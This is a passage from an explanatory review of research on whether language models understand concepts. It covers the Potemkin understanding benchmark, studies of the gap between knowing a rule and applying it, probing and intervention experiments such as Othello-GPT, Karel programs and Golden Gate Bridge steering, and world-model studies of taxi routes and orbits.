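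Those three models date from 2025, and the puzzles had been public since 2023. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts and gave each one ten test grids. An unintended rule that happens to work on one grid is unlikely to work on all ten. The open reasoning models they tested averaged 54.4% on the old puzzles and 31.2% on the new ones, though the new ones may also be harder.

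The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten right in only 23%. Faulty puzzles can't explain most of this gap, because in 69% of the puzzles every grid was solved by at least one of the models. But Qwen may have known the right rule for some of the puzzles it didn't complete. A model that knew the right rule but had a 10% chance of making a slip on each grid would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To separate slips from wrong rules, researchers could check whether the errors occur mainly on grids where a plausible unintended rule gives a different answer from the intended one.

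Mondorf and colleagues tested only open models, so their results may not hold for the leading commercial ones. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 400 older public puzzles of the same type. The models produced the right grid for 84% to 89% of the puzzles, but did considerably worse when they also had to define the rule and use it in other ways.

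## Whether a model that can define a concept can also use it

A teacher can usually tell whether a student understands haikus by asking for a definition and a few examples. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that the same questions may reveal much less about a language model, because a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no student would.

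"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" opens with an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered that it doesn't. The researchers argue that no human would give this combination of answers.

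### Why a few questions can be enough

Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept. For haikus, X contains possible definitions as well as poems that may or may not be haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues define an *interpretation* of the concept as a function that sorts these strings:

f: X → {0, 1}

It gives 1 to every string that counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people have, including mistaken ones. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of strings for which this holds:

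if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, any person who gets everything in S right has the correct interpretation.

Take a haiku to be a poem whose three lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and suppose that people make only two mistakes about this. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, which is the researchers' own example, and others accept any three lines with 17 syllables in total. Three poems are enough to tell everyone apart:

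| What the person thinks a haiku is | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 6-6-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | Yes | No | No |
| 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes | No |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables | Yes | No | Yes |

The first and third poems form a keystone set. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables gets the first one wrong, and someone who only checks that the syllables total 17 gets the third one wrong, so both poems are needed. A definition could be a keystone by itself if nobody with a mistaken idea of haikus would define them correctly.

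A model might sort these three poems correctly but reject every 5-7-5 poem that contains a question mark. If no poem in the test has a question mark, the model passes even though its interpretation is wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. Formally, f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*. Each string that the model gets wrong is a "potemkin".

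The number of questions an examiner needs depends on how many interpretations are possible. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to sort ten poems into haikus and other poems. If a solver might use any of them, the examiner has to ask about all ten poems, because the solver could be wrong about any poem left out. If the only possible interpretations are the three in the table, two questions are enough. An exam written for people is therefore a valid test of models if models have no interpretations that people lack.

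People's mistakes tend to be systematic. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one will answer 26 to 52 − 38, and will make the same mistake on similar problems. *MalruleLib* (2026) turns misconceptions like this into rules that a computer can run. The language models it tested solved 65.7% of the mathematics problems, but correctly predicted how a student with a misconception would answer a new type of problem only 40.5% of the time.

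Even systematic mistakes can be numerous. Many people think a haiku has to be about nature, and they would pass the test in the table if the 5-7-5 poem described a pond. The quality of a keystone set therefore depends on how complete the examiner's list of human mistakes is. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Mancoridis and colleagues offer no way to prove that a set is sufficient.

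### The benchmark and its results

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that correctly defined a concept could also use it. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to define each concept and then use it in three ways. They classified examples as instances or non-instances, generated new instances under extra constraints, and edited examples so that they became instances or stopped being instances.

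The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. The source of the other labels depended on the subject:

| | Who supplied or labelled the examples to classify | Who graded what the models generated and edited |
|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | The researchers, partly using poems from recent competitions | The researchers |
| Game theory | Economics PhD students | A computer program |
| Psychological biases | Psychologists, who labelled 40 Reddit posts | Psychologists |

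The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, their failure rates in using it, which the paper calls potemkin rates, were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

The first of these numbers does not mean that the models misclassified 55% of the examples. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing:

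potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy) = 2 × (1 − 0.725) = 0.55

The models were right 72.5% of the time and wrong 27.5% of the time. The LessWrong post complains, reasonably, that the doubling makes the results look worse, but it then halves the figures for generating and editing as well, which the researchers had not doubled. GPT-4o's rate for generating game-theory examples was 0.78, which is seven failures in nine attempts. Half of that would be three and a half failures. (The conference version of the paper prints an overall rate of 0.44 for classifying, but its rates for the seven models average 0.55.)

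Averaging the seven models' results and undoing the doubling gives these error rates by subject:

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The differences between subjects suggest that the tasks measured other things besides grasp of the concept. Models were better at recognising instances in game theory than in any other subject, but by far the worst at producing them. To produce them, models had to satisfy constraints such as making a player choose the first action with a specified probability in equilibrium, which takes some algebra as well as a grasp of equilibrium. One constraint, as the paper prints it, is impossible to satisfy because it requires a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice across both players. In a symmetric game, a player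 who chooses A against B gets the same payoff whether they are the first or second player, so every payoff appears at least twice. This affects only one of the nine concepts, so it could explain about 11 of the 71 percentage points. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edited examples, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory.

With the psychological biases, the labels are more likely to be the problem. Models had to decide, for instance, whether someone complaining about a partner on Reddit was showing "naive cynicism", and the correct answer was the one most of three psychologists had chosen. If the majority was wrong about one post in ten, a model that made no mistakes would still appear to have an error rate of 10%, and doubling that gives a potemkin rate of 0.20. But the labels can't explain the whole result, because leaving out the biases would lower the error rate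 for classifying only from 27.5% to about 25%.

### Whether people would do better

The argument holds only if people who can define a concept can also use it. The LessWrong post denies this, since students memorise definitions to pass exams. It offers no data, but few teachers would disagree. People can also use a concept they struggle to define. *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) describes a writer who rejects a revision because it blurs the distinction between an observation and its cause, although she struggles to say what the distinction is. Repeating the original sentence would not have shown that she grasped the distinction.

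A matched human baseline would settle much of this. Researchers could give the models' prompts to people who had defined a concept correctly, and have graders mark the answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Mancoridis and colleagues instead rely on selected failures that, in their view, a person who understood the concept would not make. GPT-4o, for example, correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would do, and most people who could state the rule would probably find one. Examples chosen for being striking don't show how people would do on the other problems, particularly those about equilibria. Even the LessWrong post's author doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time, but nobody has measured the rate.

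Defining a concept correctly may also be too weak a test of understanding it. In textbooks and encyclopedias, the definition is the sentence that most often accompanies a concept's name, so a model can learn it without learning anything else about the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge this concern and simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly. They counted a model that passed as understanding the concept if it then answered ten more questions correctly. This measure rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four added examples, which they describe as a modest gain.

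However, ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A student who got each question right 85% of the time would have a 0.20 probability of meeting it (0.85¹⁰), and at 91% the probability would be 0.39. The improvement from 0.19 to 0.40 is therefore about what one would see if the extra examples had selected solvers with 91% accuracy instead of 85%. Four questions can't be expected to select much more accurate solvers than that, whether they are people or models.

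### When a model disagrees with itself

A model with a wrong but consistent idea of haikus would write 5-8-5 poems and also accept them as haikus. To see whether the models were consistent, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each one for five instances and five non-instances of every concept. In a separate conversation, they showed the model each of its own examples and asked whether the example was an instance of the concept. They called the rate of disagreement *incoherence*, and again doubled it.

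Without the doubling, the nine models in this test gave conflicting answers in 11% of cases on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and about 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but no more than 2% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. High incoherence is more informative than low incoherence, because at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong, and the examiner doesn't need to know which. A model can score zero and still misinterpret the concept, as the consistent believer in 5-8-5 would.

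Incoherence is also a problem for the formal definition of potemkin understanding, which assumes that a model has a single interpretation f. GPT-4o treated "out" and "soft" as a rhyme when it completed the poem, but not when it judged the pair. An examiner would therefore find a potemkin if they inferred f from the poem, but not if they inferred it from the judgement. Mancoridis and colleagues deliberately leave open how to infer f from a model's outputs, but if two reasonable methods give opposite values for the same string, it is misleading to say that the model has an interpretation and that it is wrong.

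"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" also includes an automated test that covers more subjects. A model first answers a question from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice questions. If it answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and produces a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades all these answers, and it fails whenever it marks an original answer wrong or an altered one right. The models failed 31% of the time. The paper doubles this rate to 0.62, on a scale where random grading would score 1.

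The researchers present this rate as a lower bound. If the model rejects its own answer, it made a mistake either in answering or, if the answer was correct, in grading. If it accepts a wrong answer, it made both mistakes and neither is counted, so the true rate can only be higher. In the researchers' example, Claude correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, then marked that answer wrong.

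The result is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every such mistake comes from misunderstanding the concept. But the test also counts careless slips and failures to insert a real error when asked for one. A model that accepted every answer as correct would be wrong about half of them and get a rate of 1, however well it had answered the questions. That may help explain why o3-mini had one of the worse results on this test (0.66) although it almost never disagreed with its own examples.

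### The gap in newer models

All seven models in the main benchmark date from 2024 or early 2025, and it seems no one has published a repeat of it with models from 2026. Other studies have looked for similar gaps in newer models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared models' ability to judge whether an item is acceptable with their ability to list acceptable items. GPT-4o had shown a similar gap when it could judge a rhyme but not supply one. On a simple version of the task, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus were 93% to 96% accurate at judging, but their lists scored 26 points lower for GPT-5.1 and 8 points lower for Opus. Both models had a large gap on code. The experimenters turned off the models' reasoning, so neither could draft a list and check it before answering.

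A model can also know a rule but fail to follow it. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models arbitrary rules for tasks on a computer or with a simulated robot. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of the questions about the robot rules but completed only 20% of the robot tasks. Much of this gap probably comes from the difficulty of controlling a robot arm through a screen. On computer tasks, which don't have that problem, Astra succeeded 76% of the time when only one rule applied.

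Liu and colleagues also gave each task three different rules, so that a model with a fixed habit could satisfy at most one. Astra succeeded under all three on 38% of the computer tasks. Three independent attempts with a 76% chance each would all succeed 44% of the time (0.76³), which is only slightly higher, so the drop is weak evidence that Astra was following habits instead of the rules. Without the rules, success fell to at most 8%.

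*ICLWorld* doesn't separate the difficulty of acting from the difficulty of applying the rule. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses only written questions. The researchers took Korean exam questions and wrote new ones that required the same knowledge but made it harder to apply. In the hardest, two rules compete and the solver has to decide which one governs the case. For three Korean models, the share of errors in which the model had the relevant knowledge but misapplied it rose from 37% to 77%. Such errors continued even when the researchers supplied the knowledge. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers kept only those that a weaker model had got wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how often models misapply what they know in ordinary use.

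Some evidence points the other way. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-5.4-mini was better at stating the solution than at carrying it out, but Qwen3.5-27B showed the reverse on tasks about procedures. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which tested models in Minecraft, reports that the gap in applying knowledge is shrinking rapidly in the strongest models. Their larger remaining problem was identifying what they needed to find out.

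### What inconsistency means on each view

The view that text alone can't supply meaning doesn't depend on these results. For Bender and Koller, even a perfectly consistent model would have learned only form if it was trained only on text. If a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold, then GPT-4o didn't contradict itself about "out" and "soft". Neither output meant anything, and readers find a contradiction because they interpret both.

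If models learn only the statistics that accompany concepts, they should find it easier to define a concept than to apply it to new examples. The results fit this view, but its supporters must also explain why the models classified most examples correctly, including poems written after the models were trained. The evidence for this view would be stronger if models defined "haiku" and "accismus" (pretending to refuse something one wants) equally well but were much worse at using accismus, the rarer concept.

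The findings are hardest to reconcile with the conceptual-role theory that Piantadosi and Hill defend. If a concept consists of its connections to other concepts, then the connection between "ABAB" and a particular pair of rhyming words is part of the concept. A model that lacks this connection can't have the whole concept stored elsewhere. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that having a concept is a matter of degree. GPT-4o would then have the part needed to explain and judge, and less of the part needed to write.

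If a model uses both rules and shortcuts, we should expect it to be inconsistent, because it may explain a task with one mechanism and perform it with another. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 but added by another method. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) applies this idea to the rhyme example. It objects to the comparison with a fake village, which has nothing behind its facade, because GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and detect the error. The mechanism GPT-4o needed for writing may have been absent, inactive, misapplied or outweighed by others, and the wrong word alone can't show which. The paper cites an experiment on balancing brackets in which strengthening a model's more reliable mechanisms raised its accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

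They accept that people can sometimes explain something without being able to do it, or do it without being able to explain it, but they think the two abilities go together often enough in people for one to be good evidence of the other. In their view, an examiner should test a model separately on each ability that matters.

If a model has the right mechanism but other mechanisms outweigh it, a hint should often be enough to make the model use it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, using short stories about what people know. In such a story, a woman might carry a sealed box of chocolates without knowing that a colleague has emptied it. A small Llama 3.1 model recognised the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. With two options to choose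 from, it did much worse than guessing, perhaps because it predicted what someone who knew the facts would do. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised the figure to 63.2%. The model could therefore use the idea of a false belief much better than its first answers suggested, although the reminder supplied part of the reasoning and the model still got more than a third of the predictions wrong.

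## Whether the concept is represented inside the model and used there

A hint can show indirectly that a model has an ability it failed to use. Researchers with access to the network can also look inside it. Sometimes they have to, because two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still work very differently.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the whole picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. The researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture, which shows how the network builds up the skull.

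The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site altered the networks behind them to produce the next generation. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by giving one with the same layout random weights and training it in the usual way to match the first skull pixel by pixel, and the two finished pictures look identical.

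In the bred network, the left and right sides are symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output. Changing some weights in the bred network resizes the mouth or makes the skull wink, and the picture remains a skull, whereas changing a weight in the trained network distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured", because disconnected parts handle what should be one regularity, and "entangled", because parts that should be independent affect each other.

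Two short programs can differ in the same way. Suppose a face has one eye 3 units to the left of the midline and the other 3 units to the right. One program measures each pixel's distance from the midline and paints an eye wherever the distance is 3. The other has separate instructions for positions −3 and 3. Both draw the same face, but changing a 3 to a 4 moves both eyes in the first program and only one eye in the second.

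The skulls show that identical behaviour can hide different organisation. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training is worse than breeding, because the target was a picture that breeding had already found. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models are fractured too, and support this with examples. In one, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They accept that such errors become rarer as models grow, but argue that the fractures may remain. If so, tests of a model's answers will become less useful for finding the fractures.

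### What a probe can read

Researchers make a probe by training a small classifier on a network's activations. To find out whether a model distinguishes living things from objects, they could run it on thousands of sentences, record its activations at each noun, and train the probe to predict "living" or "not living". The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

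score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

It answers "living" if the score is above zero. The researchers then test it on sentences that it didn't see in training.

Suppose the probe is right 96% of the time. The network may have organised its activations around the distinction, or the probe itself may have learned that "horse" is living and "spoon" isn't. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking this by giving every noun a random label, so that "horse" and "spoon" might both be in group 1 and "robin" in group 0, and training a new probe on these control labels. The network can't have learned the groups, because the researchers made them up for the test.

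If the new probe scores 71%, where guessing would give 50%, it could have memorised the labels of 42% of the nouns and guessed the rest (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71). The 25-point gap between that score and the 96% on the real labels is evidence that the real distinction is easier to read from the activations than an arbitrary one. If a larger probe scored 97% on the real labels and 95% on the random ones, its higher score would be almost no evidence about the network.

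Even a good result shows only that the network contains the information. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but they don't control when the tree grows. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to intervene on the activations that carry it.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The training data included neither the board nor the rules, and each square was represented by an arbitrary token.

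After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. When the researchers removed all games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new model on the rest, its error rate on the full test was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about half the time. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

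| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control. If the nonlinear probe were working out the board by itself, it should have succeeded with the untrained network too, but it succeeded only with the trained ones.

To test whether the model used its representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations mid-calculation until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from white to black. They then let the model finish and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it.

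They repeated this with boards that no legal game could produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because the model can't have learned the legal moves for an impossible board by copying games. It must have calculated them from something that works like a board.

Because linear probes performed poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the model stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same network and found that linear probes worked better when discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, than when they were labelled "black" and "white". A disc that is "mine" is black on black's turn and white on white's turn, and a linear probe can't make that switch because it only computes a weighted sum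 of the activations. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher's labels categorize the same facts differently from the network's representation.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that models other than Othello-GPT also represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models on the game, including T5, Mistral and Llama 2, and recovered the layout of the board from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy. But Othello differs from most things people write about, because it has a few exact rules and its training data contained no mistakes.

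### Robot programs

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) studies computer code instead of games. The programs control Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Each training example showed five starting grids, the five grids that a program turned them into, and then the program. The model trained on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. It never saw the intermediate grids, such as those after the first or second command.

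After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. For the first half of training it had babbled, at one point producing nine "pick up a marker" commands for every set of grids. It then produced varied but mostly wrong programs, and in the last quarter its accuracy rose from 25% to over 90%.

Jin and Rinard used probes to read, for each point in the program, where the robot would be, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. On a combined measure, a linear probe scored 63.2% and the strongest nonlinear probe 82.3%. In the second half of training, these scores rose closely in step with the share of correct programs.

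The probe, rather than the network, might still have worked out the robot's position. If the activations held only a list of the commands so far, a probe could learn what each command does and calculate the position from the list. Jin and Rinard therefore changed the meanings of the commands and trained new probes to read where the robot would be under the changed meanings. Probes that worked from a list of commands should do about as well as before, but the new probes did worse. The network's activations therefore fit the commands' real meanings better than the changed ones.

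The researchers changed the labels for the probe and left the model's activations alone, although this experiment is sometimes described as an intervention. It is good evidence that the robot's state is present in the network, but weaker evidence that the network uses it. Jin and Rinard also report that the activations predict states the program has yet to reach. Two commands ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3%, compared with the 75.6% that would have come from assuming the robot's state stayed the same. One command ahead, the probe scored 79.2%, below the 83.9% from the same assumption.

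The results are relevant to Bender and Koller's example of a model that trains on Java code and then has to run a program. Jin and Rinard's training text included what each program did to five grids, so it contained more evidence of meaning than code alone. With that evidence, the model learned something about the intermediate steps of a program's execution just by predicting tokens.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

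Nobody can list all the properties worth probing for in a large language model. Sparse autoencoders let researchers start from the activations instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a very large dictionary, and researchers then find out what each feature responds to. In 2024, Templeton and others at Anthropic used this method on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Beckmann and Queloz use as their main example of a concept.

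As Beckmann and Queloz explain, the feature's response to many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge shows only that it is sensitive to the bridge. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would respond too. The Anthropic researchers therefore also checked the feature's specificity by looking at everything that activated it. It responded weakly to some similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco, but strongly only to the Golden Gate Bridge.

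Researchers then tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature's effect by fixing its activation at ten times its normal maximum, a kind of intervention called steering. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answers that it has none. With the feature turned up, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and suspension cables. It also brought conversations on other subjects back to the bridge.

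Claude's answer about its physical form is more informative than its repeated mentions of the bridge. A feature that only made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely could produce the repeated mentions, but Claude also gave correct details about the bridge and fitted them to a question about itself. The result shows how the feature can affect the output. It doesn't show how much the feature contributes to an ordinary answer about San Francisco, because ten times the feature's maximum activation is far outside normal operation. Turning the feature off and asking such questions would test that more directly.

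Other features respond to varied examples. Beckmann and Queloz mention one for eyes, which is active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the colon in ":)", and for code that draws an eye when run. The word "eye" needn't appear near any of these, so a simple association with that word wouldn't explain the feature's activity.

### Measuring presence and use separately

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) measured both whether a property is present in a network and how often the network uses it, for relations such as "Osaka is part of Japan" and "a dolphin is a mammal". They kept only relations that a model could already identify correctly in a multiple-choice test. They used linear methods to find a vector for each category, such as "part of Japan", and tested the vectors on new branches of the hierarchy.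 For places, for example, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

To measure presence, they checked whether a thing's activations best matched the vector for the right category. To measure use, they changed the activations. With the text "Paris is part of", they subtracted the vector for France, added the one for Germany, and counted a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

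| | Right category read | Prediction changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

Researchers can usually read a concept from a model's activations more often than they can change the model's answer by editing them, and the gap can be very large. On a slightly different set of examples, Sakata and colleagues read the right category for 80% of organisms in Qwen3 14B, but their edits changed only 12% of its predictions. The model may store the category in the direction they edited but use another copy elsewhere. Or the edits may have been too crude, since the researchers added the same vector at every layer. Either way, 80% would be a misleading estimate of how often this direction controls the model's answer.

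Changing "France" to "Germany" also shows only modest use of the concept, because the model only has to name the category. A better test would be to move Paris to Germany and then ask what language people speak in Paris. Anthropic researchers did something similar when they replaced Texas with California inside Claude, and the model then named California's capital.

A model may also retrieve the right information too late to use it. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes work by Mor Geva's group on questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The models readily identified the singer as Stevie Wonder. When they got the mother wrong, it was often because the singer's identity reached the later layers too late for the second step, finding his mother.

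Much other research on the geometry of concepts tests only whether a concept is represented in the model, not whether the model uses it. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found that context shifts the activations for different words in different ways, and that these shifts follow a pattern common to several families of models. They could use the shifts in one model to predict some of those in another, and co-occurrence counts didn't explain the similarity. This makes the pattern less likely to be an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show that the models' answers depend on it.

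### A street map with impossible streets

A network can use a representation of the world that is accurate in some parts and badly wrong in others. Keyon Vafa of Harvard and colleagues trained a language model on taxi journeys in New York to see whether it would learn the map of Manhattan. According to Communications of the ACM, the model produced usable routes, but when the researchers reconstructed its implied map, they found nonexistent flyovers and direct connections between streets. When they added closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes.

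Ordinary journeys did not reveal the problem because they mostly follow streets that taxis use often. A closed street forces the model to use connections that it has rarely needed to get right. The taxi model fits the philosopher Ben Levinstein's view that a language model's internal models are hypotheses about some parts of the world, which help determine what it says and work alongside shallower methods.

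### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns this force.

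Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. If it had already been using Newton's law, it should have needed few examples to learn this.

It did badly on our own solar system, even after training on 1% of the true forces. The researchers also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and used software to find the simplest formula that fitted its answers. The true formula is

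F = GMm / r²

where M and m are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses.

Some of this failure may have been unavoidable. A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, or GM/r², so the planet's own mass cancels out and hardly affects its path. A model given only positions therefore has little chance of working out the planet's mass, which it needs to calculate the force exactly. But it can calculate the distance from the positions, and three of the five formulas left distance out. A model that had learned Newton's law and lacked only the planets' masses should have done better.

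Vafa and colleagues use the same idea, which they call an inductive bias probe, to test for other kinds of knowledge. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read activations. It examines how the network generalises when it learns new tasks from a few examples. One of their networks learned sequences of moves by a walker on a row of five squares. Starting from square 1, the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end on square 2. The researchers gave each square a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few labelled sequences, and looked at the labels it gave to others. They repeated this with many random labellings and calculated two scores:

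- **Respecting state** measures how consistently the network gives the same label to two sequences that end on the same square.
- **Distinguishing state** measures how well it avoids always giving the same label to two sequences that end on different squares.

On both scales, a perfect model would score 1 and an uninformative model would score 0. A network needs to do well on both, because one that gave every sequence the same label would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish between different states. In Othello, the "state" is the whole board.

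| Task and network | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, transformer before pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Walker, transformer after pretraining | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Walker, LSTM after pretraining | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer before pretraining | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, transformer after pretraining | 0.70 | 0.62 |

After pretraining, the walker networks predicted a legal move every time and the Othello networks did so at least about 90% of the time. Yet learning Othello didn't make the transformer any more likely to treat two games with the same board alike, and made it more likely to confuse different boards. Vafa and colleagues found that one reason was that the networks tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board still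 allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

Two points may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, who could read and change Othello-GPT's representation of the board. First, with an error rate of 1.7% per square, a probe would get all 64 squares right only about a third of the time if the errors were independent (0.983⁶⁴). Second, the experiments test different kinds of use. Li and colleagues showed that their model uses information about the board to choose legal moves, the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new, as a person who knew the game would if asked which player had more discs.

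### Making the network more like Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Before training, the network represents neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones, and even after training its representations only roughly reflected which intervals were close together. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly learn a law that depends on them.

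Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise in training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes could read the force (about 0.999) better than the ellipse. They conclude that the network that sees 100 positions fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, and the one that sees two computes the force, as Newton did.

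The Newtonian result is less surprising than it looks. If a planet was at position 10 a moment ago and is at 12 now, it will reach 14 next if no force acts on it. If it reaches 13.5 instead, the missing 0.5 indicates the force. In general,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that sees two positions and accurately predicts the third therefore has all the information needed to calculate the force, and a linear probe only has to add and subtract the positions. Liu and colleagues didn't change the force inside the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed, so they showed that the force is present in the network but not that the network uses it. They also found that networks with longer memories predicted orbits more accurately, so rewarding prediction alone would favour Kepler's method on this task.

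### When a mapping can find any algorithm

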